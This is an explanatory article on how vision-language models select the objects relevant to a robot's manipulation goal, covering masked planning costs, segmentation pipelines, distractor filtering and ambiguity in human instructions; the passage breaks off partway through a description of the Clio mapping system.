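# Vision-Language Models Choosing Which Objects Matter in a Robot's Goal

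## What does it mean for an object to matter in a robot's goal?

A robot that handles objects works toward a goal, which is a description of how its surroundings should be when it stops. People can give the goal in several forms, including a *goal image*, which shows the scene as it should look when the task is done, and an instruction in words, such as "put the mug on the tray". Neither form specifies which of the objects in view matter for the task, and a kitchen counter may hold twenty. Deciding which ones matter is called *object selection*. Users once did this by hand, marking the objects in the image. Many recent systems instead use a *vision-language model* (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text.

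Robots turn a goal into movement in two main ways. One uses a *vision-language-action model* (VLA), a robot policy, usually built on a VLM, that maps camera images and an instruction directly to movements. If a VLA selects which objects matter, it does so inside the network, where the selection is hard to see. The other uses a *world model*, a learned model that predicts how the robot's actions will change the scene. A planner tries many possible actions in the world model and keeps the ones whose predicted outcome is most similar to the goal. The planner needs a formula to measure that similarity, and the formula shows exactly how much each object counts.

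### Scoring a prediction against a picture

In *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) describe the usual procedure. An encoder (a vision network already trained on other images) cuts the camera image into a 16 by 16 grid and turns each of the 256 patches into an embedding, a list of numbers (1,280 in their system) that summarises the patch. The encoder does the same to the goal image. The planner then proposes sequences of actions, the world model predicts the embeddings each sequence would lead to, and a cost function compares them with the goal's embeddings. The robot carries out the first action of the best sequence, takes a new picture and plans again.

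In a typical search described in *Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026), the planner samples 300 sequences of six actions and ranks them by cost, which is its only information about the goal. It then samples 300 more that resemble the lowest-cost ones, and continues this way for 30 rounds. A single planning step therefore requires about 14 million patch predictions.

The raw cost that Mylonas and Spyropoulos start from is the mean squared difference over all patches:

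$$C_{\text{raw}} = \frac{1}{PD}\sum_{p=1}^{P}\lVert x_p - g_p\rVert^2$$

Here x_p is the predicted embedding of patch p, g_p is the embedding of the same patch in the goal image, P is 256 and D is 1,280. The term inside the sum adds up the squared differences between the numbers in the two embeddings. The sum includes every patch and treats each one the same way, whether it shows the mug or a stretch of wall.

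Suppose the mug covers 6 of the 256 patches. It then supplies 6/256 of the terms, or about 2%. Say that a plan leaves the mug in the wrong place, with a squared error of 1 on each of its six patches and a perfect match everywhere else. The errors sum to 6. A second plan gets the mug exactly right but ends with a small error of 0.03 on each of the other 250 patches. Those errors sum to 7.5, so the planner prefers the plan that failed. (A misplaced mug also spoils the patches where it wrongly stands, which raises the count from six to about twelve. The background then needs an error of 0.05 per patch to outweigh it, which is still small.)

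The embeddings of background patches can differ even when nothing in the background moves. *DDP-WM* (Yin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) points out that in encoders such as DINOv2, each patch's embedding also carries information about the rest of the image, so when an object moves, the embeddings of static patches shift slightly even though their pixels stay the same. Some of the background can also move. *JEPA-Bisim* (2026) reports that in a maze task with drifting coloured dots unrelated to the goal, the dots could dominate the predictions of a patch-based world model, and its planning got worse.

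The robot is the largest moving thing in most robot images. In *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) measured how much it contributes to the planner's cost. In a simulator, they placed the arm and the object independently, in 30 configurations for each task. They compared the cost when only the hand was shifted by 5 cm with the cost when only the object was off target, by the margin that separates success from failure. Across nine object tasks, the cost was 2.6 to 14 times higher for the hand shift. Robot patches filled about half of the image and accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance. Consistent with this, the planner solved 0 of 72 episodes on six object tasks but succeeded 96% of the time on a control task that only required the arm to reach a position.

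Bad predictions can't explain that zero, because Sakib and colleagues ran every candidate sequence in an exact copy of the simulator. The embeddings also contained the object's position, since a simple linear readout located it well within the success margin, but the averaging drowned out that information. Embeddings do somewhat better than raw pixels. *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (2026) says researchers stopped comparing pixels because large objects such as the arm dominated the comparison. But Sakib and colleagues found that switching to embeddings only reduced the imbalance, from between 6 and 35 times in pixels to roughly 2 to 14 times for most of the encoders.

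### Counting only some of the patches

The obvious repair is to sum over the patches that matter and skip the rest. Write M for the set of selected patches and |M| for their number:

$$C_{\text{mask}} = \frac{1}{|M|D}\sum_{p\in M}\lVert x_p - g_p\rVert^2$$

If M contains the six patches that the mug should occupy, the mug accounts for all of the cost instead of 2% of it, and the plan that failed in the example above no longer has the lowest cost. M comes from a *mask*, a map of the image that marks which pixels belong to a chosen object or region.

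Yin and colleagues tested a cost of this kind on Push-T, a task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a given pose. Their planner succeeded in 98% of cases with the masked cost and 90% without it. The older dense model used for comparison also scored 90%, so the planner had a higher success rate than that model only with the mask, though the mask does not account for its gain in speed.

Their system compares the current image with the goal image pixel by pixel and keeps the regions that differ, so nobody selects an object. Difference is a good proxy for relevance on Push-T, where only a block and a pusher move, but a worse one on a kitchen counter. If somebody has turned the kettle since the goal picture was taken, the kettle's patches go into M along with the mug's. The arm's patches do too if the arm was parked elsewhere.

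Changing the goal image can also make a planner attend to the object, without masking. Sakib and colleagues kept the raw cost and replaced the final goal image with a frame from 20 steps ahead in a recorded demonstration of the same episode. That solved 65 of the 72 episodes, because an arm that follows a recorded path takes the object along with it. They treat the figure as an upper bound, since a robot on a new task has no such recording. Some failures of the raw cost are unrelated to which patches count. In the mazes Mylonas and Spyropoulos worked on, a ball just across a wall from the goal looks close to it but has a long path to reach it, and a mask around the ball would not help.

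### Why a goal image does not settle what matters

The difficulty with the kettle predates world models. In *Rearrangement*, Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020) proposed a standard task for robots that act in rooms, in which the robot must bring an environment into a specified state. They define the goal as a *set* of acceptable states, and a goal image as a rendering of one state from that set. They note that such an image may be underspecified. If an object is out of view, many placements of it are compatible with the goal, and a picture is a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another. Language has the same weakness, since many arrangements satisfy "move the blue block to the right edge of the table".

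For objects that *are* in view, the problem is that the picture specifies too much. A photograph of the mug on the tray also records the angle of the kettle's handle and the folds in a tea towel. The robot can't tell from this one picture whether the set of acceptable states includes one with the mug on the tray and the handle turned the other way. To narrow this down, Batra and colleagues suggest letting the robot also explore the environment in states that are not the goal, so that it can separate important attributes from unimportant ones.

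The problem never becomes acute in their benchmark, because the experiment's designer knows the acceptable set and writes completion tests that cover only the directly relevant objects. A robot in a home kitchen has no such designer, so someone or something else has to supply the list of relevant objects.

### The mask as a goal

A mask is the usual way to specify which objects matter in a goal, and the usual tool for drawing one from a click, a box or a phrase is a *segmentation model*. *SAM 3* (Carion, Gustafson and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's current model of this type. Its predecessors drew one object for each click or box. SAM 3 also accepts a short noun phrase and returns a mask for every object that matches it, so "mug" on a counter with three mugs gives three masks. Carion and colleagues acknowledge that the task is inherently ambiguous, because "mouse" may mean an animal or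 a device, and it is unclear whether a mirror includes its frame. A segmentation model determines where each object ends, but deciding which of the three mugs the goal concerns is a separate step.

Either a person or a VLM can decide which objects matter. In *Affordance-Based Manipulation Planning with Text Goals and Sim-to-Real Generalisation* (2026), the user marks the objects that the goal text names, a segmentation model proposes masks for them, and the user picks the best mask. In *RAIN* (2026), SAM 3 proposes the candidates and a VLM picks among them.

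Besides trimming a cost function, a mask can serve as the goal itself, as in *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Shahriar, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which the *Reinforcement Learning Journal* published in 2026. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, a robot learns by trial and error a single policy that can pursue many goals, and it receives the current goal as an input on each attempt. Here that input is a black-and-white image that marks the target's region. The system adds it to the camera image as a fourth channel beside red, green and blue, and redraws it at every time step as the camera moves. *Hard masking* deletes the unselected patches, but here the policy still sees the whole scene and learns to rely on the marked part. This is closer to *soft masking*, where the system is only trained or weighted to rely less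 on what nobody selected.

The mask can also supply the reward, so nobody has to measure the object's position in space. With a camera on the robot's wrist, the target fills more of the view as the hand gets closer. Shahriar and colleagues compute the reward as 2/(1 + e^(−10R′)) − 1, where R′ is the fraction of pixels that the mask covers. A target that fills 2% of the view gives a reward of about 0.10, and one that fills 20% gives about 0.76.

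In the main experiment, a robot arm had 150 time steps to bring its gripper within 10 cm of a target chosen at random from three to five everyday objects on a simulated table. Training used fifteen objects, and the test added five new ones. Policies given a mask of the target reached it in 99.9% of trials, for both familiar and new objects. Policies given its exact 3D position succeeded in 98.9% of trials with familiar objects and 98.8% with new ones. Policies given a close-up picture of the target, a text embedding or a numerical label learned poorly. It makes sense that masks worked equally well for new objects, because the policy only has to move to where the mask is and doesn't have to recognise the object.

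In these simulations, the simulator supplied correct masks, called *ground-truth masks*, so the 99.9% measures only how well a robot reaches an object that has already been correctly selected. On a real arm, with an object detector drawing the masks, a policy trained in simulation still came within 15 cm of the target in 92 to 96% of trials. When a second arm learned from scratch in the real world, one detector worked, but another produced so many false detections that the arm followed them and never learned the task. Shahriar and colleagues say that the detector limits how well the robot can perform. Their masks are also boxes around the object rather than outlines. A box around a mug is enough for reaching it but doesn't show where the handle is.

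### Four ways to matter

In all of these experiments one object matters, and it matters because the robot has to go to it or move it. Ordinary tasks involve more. Take the instruction "put the mug on the tray", on a counter where a kettle stands in front of the mug and a wine glass stands next to the tray. An object can matter in four ways:

- The robot has to move it, as with the mug.
- It is the destination, as with the tray.
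- It is in the way, as with the kettle.
- The robot must leave it as it is, as with the wine glass.

The calendar on the wall behind them has no part in the task, which makes it a *distractor*.

A goal image and a cost function capture some of the four roles much better than others. An object that the robot has to move is the easiest to find because it shows up as a difference between the current image and the goal image. The destination usually looks the same in both, even though it determines where the mug should go. If someone slides the tray along the counter after the goal image is taken, matching that image puts the mug down on the bare counter.

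Objects in the robot's way matter during the movement, but the cost functions above compare only the movement's predicted end with the goal. Planning researchers worked on this problem long before VLMs were used for it. *Planning with Learned Object Importance in Large Problem Instances* (2020) trained a network to predict a set of objects sufficient for finding a plan, then removed all the others from the problem. To be sufficient, the set has to include whatever blocks the path, even if the goal never refers to it. *Addressing the Orchestration Gap in Generalist Robots via Physical Agency* (2026) includes a test in which the robot must put a doll in a basket, but the doll is hidden under a container. The attempt counts only if the doll ends up in the basket and the container does not.

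The wine glass is harder to account for because a plan that leaves it alone produces no difference for a mask to detect, and a cost that counts only the mug's patches is the same whether the glass is standing or broken. Batra and colleagues argue that a robot has not succeeded if it arranges the target objects correctly but makes a mess of everything else, so they require it to pass a separate "do no harm" test before it earns any score. In its simplest form, the test checks that no other object has moved.

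*RoboPRO* (Li, Eret and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark of 80 simulated household tasks for VLAs, with extra objects placed in the space the arm sweeps through. It counts a collision if any of these objects shifts by more than 1 cm or turns by more than 0.1 radians, or if the robot presses hard on the furniture. The best of three VLAs, π0.5, completed 61% of the tasks in clutter, but only 48% when a collision counted as failure. Li and colleagues call the extra objects distractors, but in the terms used here each has two roles at once, since it is in the way and the robot must also leave it as it is.

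Instructions for VLMs differ in how many of these roles they cover. The prompt in *UniPlan* (2026) tells the model to include objects that seem unrelated to the goal but block the task. *RoboStream* (2026) is narrower and limits the model to objects "to be manipulated or used as reference". That rule includes the mug and the tray but excludes the kettle and the wine glass.

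## How and why do builders let a vision-language model choose the objects?

In *RoboStream*, one line of a prompt sets the rule for which objects to include, and the VLM applies it again at every step of a task. Not long ago, a person chose the objects. *Task-Oriented Hierarchical Object Decomposition for Visuomotor Control* (Qian, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier system whose users scribbled over them in the camera image. In the paper's own system, GPT-4 reads the task description and names the objects in it ("open the microwave" gives "microwave"), and a segmentation model finds them.

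The simplest reason to let a model choose the objects is to save people the work of choosing them by hand. Liao, Holladay and colleagues (2026) argue in *LENS* that having engineers work out by hand what a planner should model for each task doesn't scale. Longer tasks require even more work. The hardest block-building tasks in *RoboStream* involve seven objects and six or seven moves, and a different block matters at each move, so a user marking the blocks by hand would have to stay until the tower was finished.

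Builders also want robots that cope with clutter. In *Run-time Observation Interventions Make Vision-Language-Action Models More Visually Robust*, Hancock, Ren and Majumdar (2024) added five to seven ordinary kitchen items to a scene, none of them in the arm's way. The success rates of two open-source VLAs, Octo and OpenVLA, fell by up to 40%. Builders also want robots to handle objects they were never trained on. A detector with a fixed list of categories can't find anything outside the list, whereas SAM 3 needs only a phrase, which a VLM can usually supply.

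There is some evidence that selecting objects helps. Qian and colleagues trained a real robot arm on five kitchen tasks and tested each policy in 75 trials with the irrelevant objects where they had been during training, then in 75 more with those objects moved or removed. The change reduced their policy's successes from 64 to 49, and those of a policy that received a general-purpose summary of the whole image from 58 to 18. Their system also breaks each object into parts, which may account for some of the difference, but in simulation a version that kept every object did much worse than one that kept only the selected objects. The evidence for letting a model do the selecting is weaker, because the segmentation model could not reliably recognise the simulated objects and the researchers marked them by hand for three of the five simulated tasks.

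### From an instruction to a set of masks

Most of these systems follow the same sequence, which the instruction "put the mug on the tray" can illustrate.

**Naming the objects.** The VLM turns the instruction or goal image into a short list, here "mug" and "tray". Some systems, such as Qian and colleagues', give the model only the words at this stage, so it can list the mug and the tray but cannot detect that a kettle stands in front of the mug. Others also give it the camera image, which they have to do when the goal is an image, since there may be no words. A few use a fixed rule instead of a model. *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation* (2026), for example, uses one to extract "spoon" and "towel" from "put spoon on towel".

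**Drawing the masks.** Builders then pass the names to a segmentation model, which draws the masks. They divide the work this way because each model does well what the other does poorly. Carion and colleagues did not design SAM 3 for long descriptions or requests that require reasoning, and they suggest pairing it with a multimodal language model for those. VLMs are poor at geometry. In *VLMs Can Describe, But Not Measure* (2026), giving a VLM masks from a segmentation model made the information about each object's geometry much better, but the VLM's recall of what the objects were stayed about the same.

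The VLM can also mark objects in the image instead of naming them. In *VG-Steer* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash draws a box around each object that matters for the instruction, and SAM 2 turns each box into a precise mask. If there are three mugs on the counter, the VLM picks the relevant one before segmentation begins.

**Choosing among the masks.** Given a phrase such as "mug", SAM 3 returns a mask for each of the three mugs, so the choice between them comes afterwards. Even a single mug can produce several masks, covering for example the whole mug, its inner surface, or the mug merged with whatever it stands on. *Learning to Compose* (2026) uses a separate query to choose among these candidates. The VLM sees the full scene with a cross on the proposed object, followed by close-ups that each highlight one candidate, and must pick the one that covers the whole object and nothing else. It can also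 answer "none", so it doesn't have to pick a mask when all of them are wrong.

Another common method is to paint a number inside each mask and ask the VLM which numbered objects are relevant to the task, so the model doesn't have to give coordinates.

**Passing the result on.** The selection can enter the rest of the system in three places:

- A policy can receive it as its target. In *RAIN*, for example, each subtask consists of a type of action and a mask of the region to act on.
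- It can filter what a policy sees, by removing everything else from the camera image.
- A planner can use it as the list of objects to model.

Some systems use more than one of these. Liao and colleagues use the same selection method to shorten a planner's object list and to filter a VLA's camera image.

**Tracking.** Querying a VLM for every camera frame would be too slow. Hancock and colleagues report that a GPT-4o query takes just under three seconds, while the policies they tested could choose actions 6 to 13 times a second. *VG-Steer* therefore runs the full procedure on the first frame, uses SAM 2's video tracker to update the masks on later frames, and queries the VLM again only when it needs to find the objects again. SAM 3 has its own tracker. On each frame, it moves the existing masks to their new positions and searches again for objects that match the phrase. It periodically replaces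 the tracked masks with confident new detections so that the tracker does not rely only on its own earlier output.

Tracking keeps the mask on the same object, so if the VLM picks the wrong mug in the first frame, the robot will usually keep pursuing it until something triggers a new query.

### The selection as a planner's list of objects

*RoboStream* follows the whole sequence. At each step it takes a colour image with depth, a goal and a record of earlier steps. The goal can be an image, such as a photograph of a finished tower, or an instruction like "hide the blue cube, then restore the original state". A VLM compares the current image with the goal and lists the relevant objects by colour and name ("red cube", "metal bowl"). It also receives the record, so it can use the same name for the same object throughout. SAM 3 then draws a mask for each name.

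The depth readings inside a mask give the object's position and extent in space. The system stores these numbers with the time and the visual features of the patches the mask covers. It then builds a graph of the distances and directions between objects, and keeps a log of events such as a planned move, an accidental collision or a cube disappearing under a cup. The VLM reads the graph, the log, the labelled image and the goal, checks that the next move is possible, and outputs that move in words. Ordinary geometry code turns the words into a position and orientation for the gripper, and none of these steps requires extra training.

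Everything in the graph and the log comes from the list of names. If the VLM leaves out an object, the planner has no stored position or history for it and can rely only on the image.

The main simulated test had eight multi-step tasks, each attempted 25 times. The system succeeded in 90.5% of attempts with the largest VLM, which has 235 billion parameters, and in 58% with an 8-billion-parameter VLM. SoFar, the better of two earlier VLM planners, succeeded in 28%. Whether the goal was given as an image or in words seems to have made little difference. With the largest VLM, success averaged 90% on the five tasks with image goals and 91% on the three with written goals, although the two groups contained different tasks.

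The real-robot tests were much smaller. When the robot had to build the hardest towers from a goal image, the method succeeded in 4 of 9 attempts, and the two earlier planners succeeded in 1 each. When the robot had to hide a block under a cup and later restore the scene, the method succeeded in 8 of 9 attempts, and the earlier planners never succeeded.

It is hard to say how much of this is due to good object selection. The memory clearly matters a great deal, since removing the graph and event log cut the simulated average from 90.5% to 14.5%. But every version tested kept the object list, so the comparison does not measure what the list contributes.

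On the real robot, errors in finding the objects caused 20.7% of failures, typically because SAM 3 lost the target among similar colours or inside a stack. This explanation points to the masks more than the object names as the source of selection errors. Mistakes in the VLM's planning, such as confusing left and right or taking a tower apart in the wrong order, caused 43.5% of failures, and the rest came from grasping, placing and moving. However, the test used brightly coloured blocks, which are easier to name than an object like "the mug I usually use".

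Selection also took little time. With the largest model, an average step took 5.15 seconds, of which naming and segmenting the objects took 0.44 seconds and the VLM's planning took most of the rest.

### Filtering what the policy sees

A VLA takes in a camera image rather than an object list, and an outside program can edit that image without changing the policy. Hancock and colleagues did this in 2024 with a system called BYOVLA ("Bring Your Own VLA"). They gave GPT-4o five worked examples and asked it to list the objects that were *not* relevant to the task. An object missing from this list merely stays in view, as often happened with some pot lids on the stove, whereas an omission from a list of relevant objects would make the filter delete something the robot needs.

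BYOVLA blurs each object on GPT-4o's list in turn and measures how much the policy's planned movement changes. An image editor then paints out only the objects whose blurring changes the movement by at least 2 mm. With Octo, this restored the 67% success rate that the policy had without distractors, while painting out everything on the list did not. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo's training data contained plenty of distractors, and that the heavily edited images resembled that data less than the cluttered ones did. With OpenVLA, success rose by 20 to 25% with or without the blurring check. A correct selection can therefore still hurt performance, depending on how the system removes the rest of the scene and what the policy was trained on.

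#### Asking for an object that isn't there

In *Clutter-Robust Vision-Language-Action Models through Object-Centric and Geometry Grounding*, Vo, Hanyu and colleagues (2025) first tested whether a policy's grasp depends on the instruction at all. They put one object on a table, such as a bottle of ketchup, and told the robot to put either that object or a different one in the bin. If the robot is told to bin mustard when only ketchup is on the table, it should do nothing. They used four grocery products and made 20 attempts for each pair of requested and visible objects.

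Three end-to-end VLAs (π0, π0-FAST and π0.5) failed this test. When the requested object was absent, they picked up the one that was present instead, often more than 75% of the time.

Vo and colleagues argue that training a VLA only to produce the right movements weakens the connection between words and objects that it inherited from its VLM. They had fine-tuned the policies on 2,000 demonstrations. Each showed a single object beside a bin, and the instruction named that object, so a policy could reproduce every demonstration by grasping whatever was on the table, without using the name. The test is good evidence that fine-tuning on single-object scenes can produce a robot that disregards the object's name, but weaker evidence about VLAs whose training included scenes with several objects and requests for each.

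#### How OBEYED-VLA selects and hides

Their remedy, OBEYED-VLA, takes the selection out of the policy. It uses two cameras, one looking over the robot's shoulder and one on its wrist, and works as follows:

1. A segmentation network outlines every object in both views. Vo and colleagues trained a small one for the purpose, because SAM models tended to split objects into fragments and ran too slowly.
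2. A VLM, the 8-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, reads the instruction without seeing any image and lists the objects involved, such as the ketchup bottle and the bin.
3. The VLM receives the shoulder view with a number painted inside each outline, and returns the numbers that match its list.
4. The system cuts the chosen objects out of the shoulder view and shows them to the VLM alongside a numbered wrist view. The VLM picks the regions that show the same objects.
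5. The system deletes everything else from both views and converts what remains into a depth map, which removes colour and texture too.

Step 4 compares one picture with another because this is more reliable than asking a VLM to recognise objects by name in the wrist camera's view, which shows them from above or at odd angles. The final step is hard masking in the strict sense, since the policy receives no trace of the unselected objects. Vo and colleagues fine-tuned π0 and π0-FAST on images processed this way, using the same demonstrations with one object each.

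With no distractors, all the policies succeeded at least 80% of the time. As Vo and colleagues added up to seven distractors, the unfiltered VLAs' success rate fell below 10%, while the filtered ones still succeeded in about 80% of 100 attempts. In a repeat of the absent-object test, the filtered policies correctly left the table alone about 95% of the time, against roughly 40% for π0.5 and 10 to 15% for the other unfiltered policies. This is probably because the filter leaves nothing on the table to grasp when the VLM finds no mustard.

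Another comparison separates the parts of the system, using familiar objects in clutter, new objects in clutter, and requests by position, such as "place the left object in the bin". The figures are success rates for π0.

| What the policy receives | Familiar objects | Requests by position | New objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered camera images | 5% | 20% | 11% |
| Selected objects, chosen separately in each view | 71% | 37% | 57% |
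| Selected objects, matched across the views | 83% | 70% | 70% |
| The same, converted to depth | 85% | 73% | 78% |

For objects in clutter, simply hiding the distractors accounts for most of the gain. Matching across views matters most for requests that identify an object by position, presumably because an object on the left in the shoulder view may not be on the left in the wrist view. The depth conversion adds little for familiar objects but adds 8 points for new ones, whose colours and labels the policy has never seen.

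The unfiltered policies were at a disadvantage here because their fine-tuning included no clutter. The comparison shows that a filter can replace cluttered training data, which is expensive to collect, but not that a filter beats a policy trained on such data.

The filter slows the robot down. Selecting objects takes 0.41 seconds per control cycle, compared with 0.15 seconds for π0. Vo and colleagues removed much of this delay by computing depth in parallel and reusing the previous selection until a new object appeared or a selected one disappeared. A complete attempt then took about 13% longer than with unfiltered π0.

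A more basic limitation of OBEYED-VLA is that it can remove obstacles from the policy's view. In a scene like the kitchen counter, the VLM in step 2 receives only the instruction, so it lists the mug and the tray, and the filter deletes the kettle between the robot and the mug. The policy would then have to reach around a kettle it can't see. Vo and colleagues tested picking and placing on a tabletop and leave obstacle avoidance to future work. They also report that when another object partly hides the target, the selected region may include both.

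### Giving the policy a target, a destination and obstacles

*MOSAIC* (Shi, Mahdavian and colleagues, 2026) leaves the camera image intact and adds information about each object's role. It extends π0.5 so that the model's own VLM backbone draws three separate masks, for the target, the destination and the obstacles. The part of the network that produces movements can use all three. As in any VLA, the policy still selects the objects internally, but here a person can look at the masks to see which ones it selected.

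To train the masks, Shi and colleagues needed examples with labelled roles. In simulation, they derived the labels automatically from recorded demonstrations. The object the robot moves is the target, and its final position indicates the destination. Every other visible object counts as an obstacle, except the robot and the fixed surroundings. In tasks with several steps, the labels change from stage to stage. On the kitchen counter, the kettle, the wine glass and even a jar at the far end that the arm never approaches would be obstacles.

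A second training signal narrows this down by training the policy to attend to objects near any part of the arm. An object's weight falls with its distance from the arm and reaches zero at 20 cm. The system also supplies depth measurements for the target and destination, but not for the obstacles, because Shi and colleagues found that the same representation did not suit obstacles.

They tested the system on RoboPRO, the benchmark of simulated household tasks that records collisions as well as success. In cluttered scenes, the success rate rose from 52.7% to 57.8%. In a smaller test on clean scenes with altered lighting, blur and slight image shifts, it rose from 65.2% to 74.9%. Using masks for only the target and destination left the success rate in cluttered scenes at 52.7%, the same as with no masks, and adding the obstacle mask raised it to 55.4%. The obstacle mask did not help in clean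 scenes, where there was little to avoid.

But the collision rate in cluttered scenes also rose, from 39.7% to 44.8%. Shi and colleagues attribute this to the policy attempting and completing more tasks, which exposes it to more collisions. That may be part of the reason, but the share of attempts that succeeded without a collision grew by only 1.6 points, from 39.7% to 41.3%. Most of the 5.1-point gain in success therefore came from attempts in which the robot finished the task but hit something along the way. The training rewards the policy for copying the demonstrated movements, drawing the masks correctly and attending to nearby objects, and none of these terms penalises a collision.

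## What does the user decide with a mask, and what does the model decide instead?

A person who marks a mug by hand usually makes more choices than they notice, and MOSAIC leaves these choices to a network. Suppose the counter holds three mugs, one with a teaspoon in it. By drawing a single mask, the user selects a particular mug, makes it the object to move, and includes or excludes the spoon. By marking something else later, the user also decides when the robot should turn to a new object. When the user gives only a sentence or a goal image, the model makes these choices.

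| Decision | What the user does with a mask | What the model must infer from "put the mug on the tray" | What the model must infer from a goal image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which instance | Marks one of the three mugs | Which mug, if the words fit all three | Which of the present mugs is the one on the tray in the picture |
| Which roles | Marks the mug, perhaps the tray, seldom the kettle or the wine glass | What blocks the way and what to leave alone | Which details of the picture are intended |
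| How large an object is | Includes or excludes the spoon | Whether "mug" covers its contents | Whether the spoon's position is part of the goal |
| When the choice changes | Marks a new object or cancels the old one | The order of the steps and when each is finished | Every step before the final scene |

Builders make some of these decisions too, since they fix how many masks a system accepts and what each one means.

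### Picking one object out of several

In Vision-Click-Action (*VCA*; Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026), the user chooses the instance by clicking on it in an overhead camera view, and gives no instruction in words. SAM 2 turns the click into a mask and tracks it, and a policy receives the mask along with the camera images and the arms' positions. The policy learned from demonstrations that people recorded by remote control, 608 for one task and 330 for another.

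In the block-sorting task, two arms had to put the block the operator clicked into the bin of the same colour, choosing from four orange and four blue blocks scattered on a table. The robot succeeded in 96 of 100 trials and never chose the wrong block. In the ring task, one arm had to pick the clicked ring out of seven that differed only in size, then slot it onto a rod. It succeeded in 94 of 100 trials and took the wrong ring in three, each time a neighbour of the clicked one.

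So the robot can pick up the wrong object even after a correct click. Kim and colleagues concluded that the mask gives the policy only a rough location, and that unmasked images from the wrist cameras guide the last part of the grasp. With a checkered cloth on the table, the policy took the wrong ring in nine of 100 trials, and its success rate fell to 76%. The same cloth caused no wrong choices among the blocks, presumably because they weren't packed together. The published counts do not separate failures caused by bad masks from failures where the policy used a good mask badly.

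These results show that clicking works, but not that it works better than language. The comparison policy had no input for the user's choice, so its success rates of 95% and 94% are for moving whichever block or ring it picked. Kim and colleagues also tried three versions that took text, but left them out of the results because their behavior was so erratic. They suspect the small text encoder was partly to blame, so the failure is weak evidence about current VLMs.

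*Multimodal Human-Intent Modeling for Contextual Robot-to-Human Handovers of Arbitrary Objects* (2025) tests more closely what pointing adds to words. A robot had to hand a person the object they wanted, and the system chose the right object 48% of the time from the person's words alone, 83% from gaze alone, and 96% from both together. The words went to a detector that could return several candidates for a phrase such as "the mug", and the system used gaze to choose among them. Gaze also led to errors, for instance when the person did not look straight at the object at first, and the words then helped to rule out other objects.

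A current VLM would probably interpret a full description better than that detector did. But if "the mug" fits three mugs equally well, no model can work out from those words which one the speaker means. It can only use a default, such as taking the nearest mug, or respond with a question.

Xu and Wu (2026), in *The Human-VLA Communication Gap*, measured how much people leave unspecified in their instructions. Fifty students with no experience of robotics watched videos of a simulated robot doing 15 tasks and wrote what they would say to get another person to do the same, for a total of 750 instructions. Xu and Wu broke each task into single moves, each with an action, an object and a destination. They checked whether the instruction stated each item outright, described it in a way that depends on the scene ("the bin on the left"), or left it out.

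For tasks with one move, people stated 89% of the items outright and left out 5%. For tasks with three or more moves, they stated 27% outright, described 47% in a way that depends on the scene, and left out 26%. The students were writing for a human helper, and people may well be more explicit with a robot. Xu and Wu chose this setup to learn how people talk when they are not adapting to a machine.

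Robots did slightly worse when an instruction relied on the scene for details, and much worse when it left out details that the scene couldn't supply either. Over 120 simulated tasks, the VLA π0.5 succeeded in 38% of attempts when the instruction spelled everything out and in 35% when the references depended on the scene. Success fell to 27% when the instruction left out the object and the destination.

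### Objects that nobody marks

A user who chooses the target by hand may still leave other roles, such as the destination, to the model. In Vision-Click-Action, the operator marks only the object to pick up. The policy learned the destinations from its demonstrations, so it puts orange blocks in the orange bin even if the operator wants them elsewhere.

Kim and colleagues tested policies with and without masks on a table covered with a dark plaid cloth, which the policies had never seen. The mask helped the robot find the block but didn't help it place the block in the bin, which had no mask. The policy with masks picked up 75 of 100 blocks, and the one without picked up 30. But the policy with masks then misplaced 31 of its 75 blocks, a rate no better than the other policy's 9 of 30.

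*Affordance-Based Manipulation Planning with Text Goals and Sim-to-Real Generalisation* lets the user mark up to three objects, each with its own mask. The goal text names these objects, as in "the small ball is on the right of the large cube". The system replaces the names with numbers, so the goal becomes "#1 is on the right of #2". This keeps the goal tied to the same objects even if a later move hides one of them or makes its original description wrong.

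A network then scores each predicted outcome using only the masks and the numbered sentence, so damage to an unnamed object does not affect the score, as with a masked cost. Unnamed obstacles still have some influence, because another network searches the whole image for places where the gripper can act without hitting anything. On the kitchen counter, such a system would take some account of the kettle but ignore the wine glass. A user could protect the glass by including it and its position in the goal text, but most people probably wouldn't think to do so.

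People leave such things out because another person would take them for granted. Xu and Wu's measure covers only actions, objects to move and destinations, so an instruction can get a perfect score without mentioning the kettle or the glass. People therefore leave out more than this measure counts.

A VLM that sees the whole counter may include a glass that the user never thought to mention, which is one of the better arguments for letting a model choose. Whether it includes the glass depends partly on the prompt. In *Unlocking Hidden Skills of Generalist Robot Policies by Steering Them* (2026), a VLM plans pick-and-place steps and points to the objects involved. The prompt allows only steps that the task asks for and forbids steps for other objects on the table. This stops the robot from tidying away things nobody mentioned, but a literal reading would also stop it from moving a kettle that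 is in the way.

### How large is an object?

A segmentation model may offer several masks for one click, which differ in how much of the area around that point they include in the object. In the affordance-planning system, the user still chooses the mask, usually taking the top one of SAM's three candidates. The user also matches the names in the goal text to objects, though the researchers expect that object recognition could do this in most cases.

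If the system always accepted SAM's top mask, little would change on that table, because it holds only balls, cubes, cups and plates. But if a model also chose which ball "the small ball" refers to, a mistake would give the planner the wrong goal.

For piles and sets, what counts as one object depends on the task. *Clio* (Maggio, Chang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a piano, which is one object for a robot that has to move it but a row of separate keys for a robot that has to play it. *Helping robots zero in on the objects that matter* (Chu, 2024) gives a more ordinary example from the same project. A robot moving a stack of books to a shelf should treat the stack as one object, but a robot fetching the green book needs to pick out that book. A user would decide by outlining the stack or the book. Clio, a mapping system for mobile robots, tries to decide from a list of tasks described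 in words.

Clio first cuts the scene into many small three-dimensional fragments. CLIP, a network that scores how well an image matches a phrase, rates each fragment against each task, and Clio sets aside the fragments that match none of them well. It then merges neighbouring fragments into larger groups, starting with the pair that has the lowest weight:

$$d_{ij} = (p_i + p_j)\; D_{JS}\big[\,p(y\mid i),\; p(y\mid j)\,\big]$$

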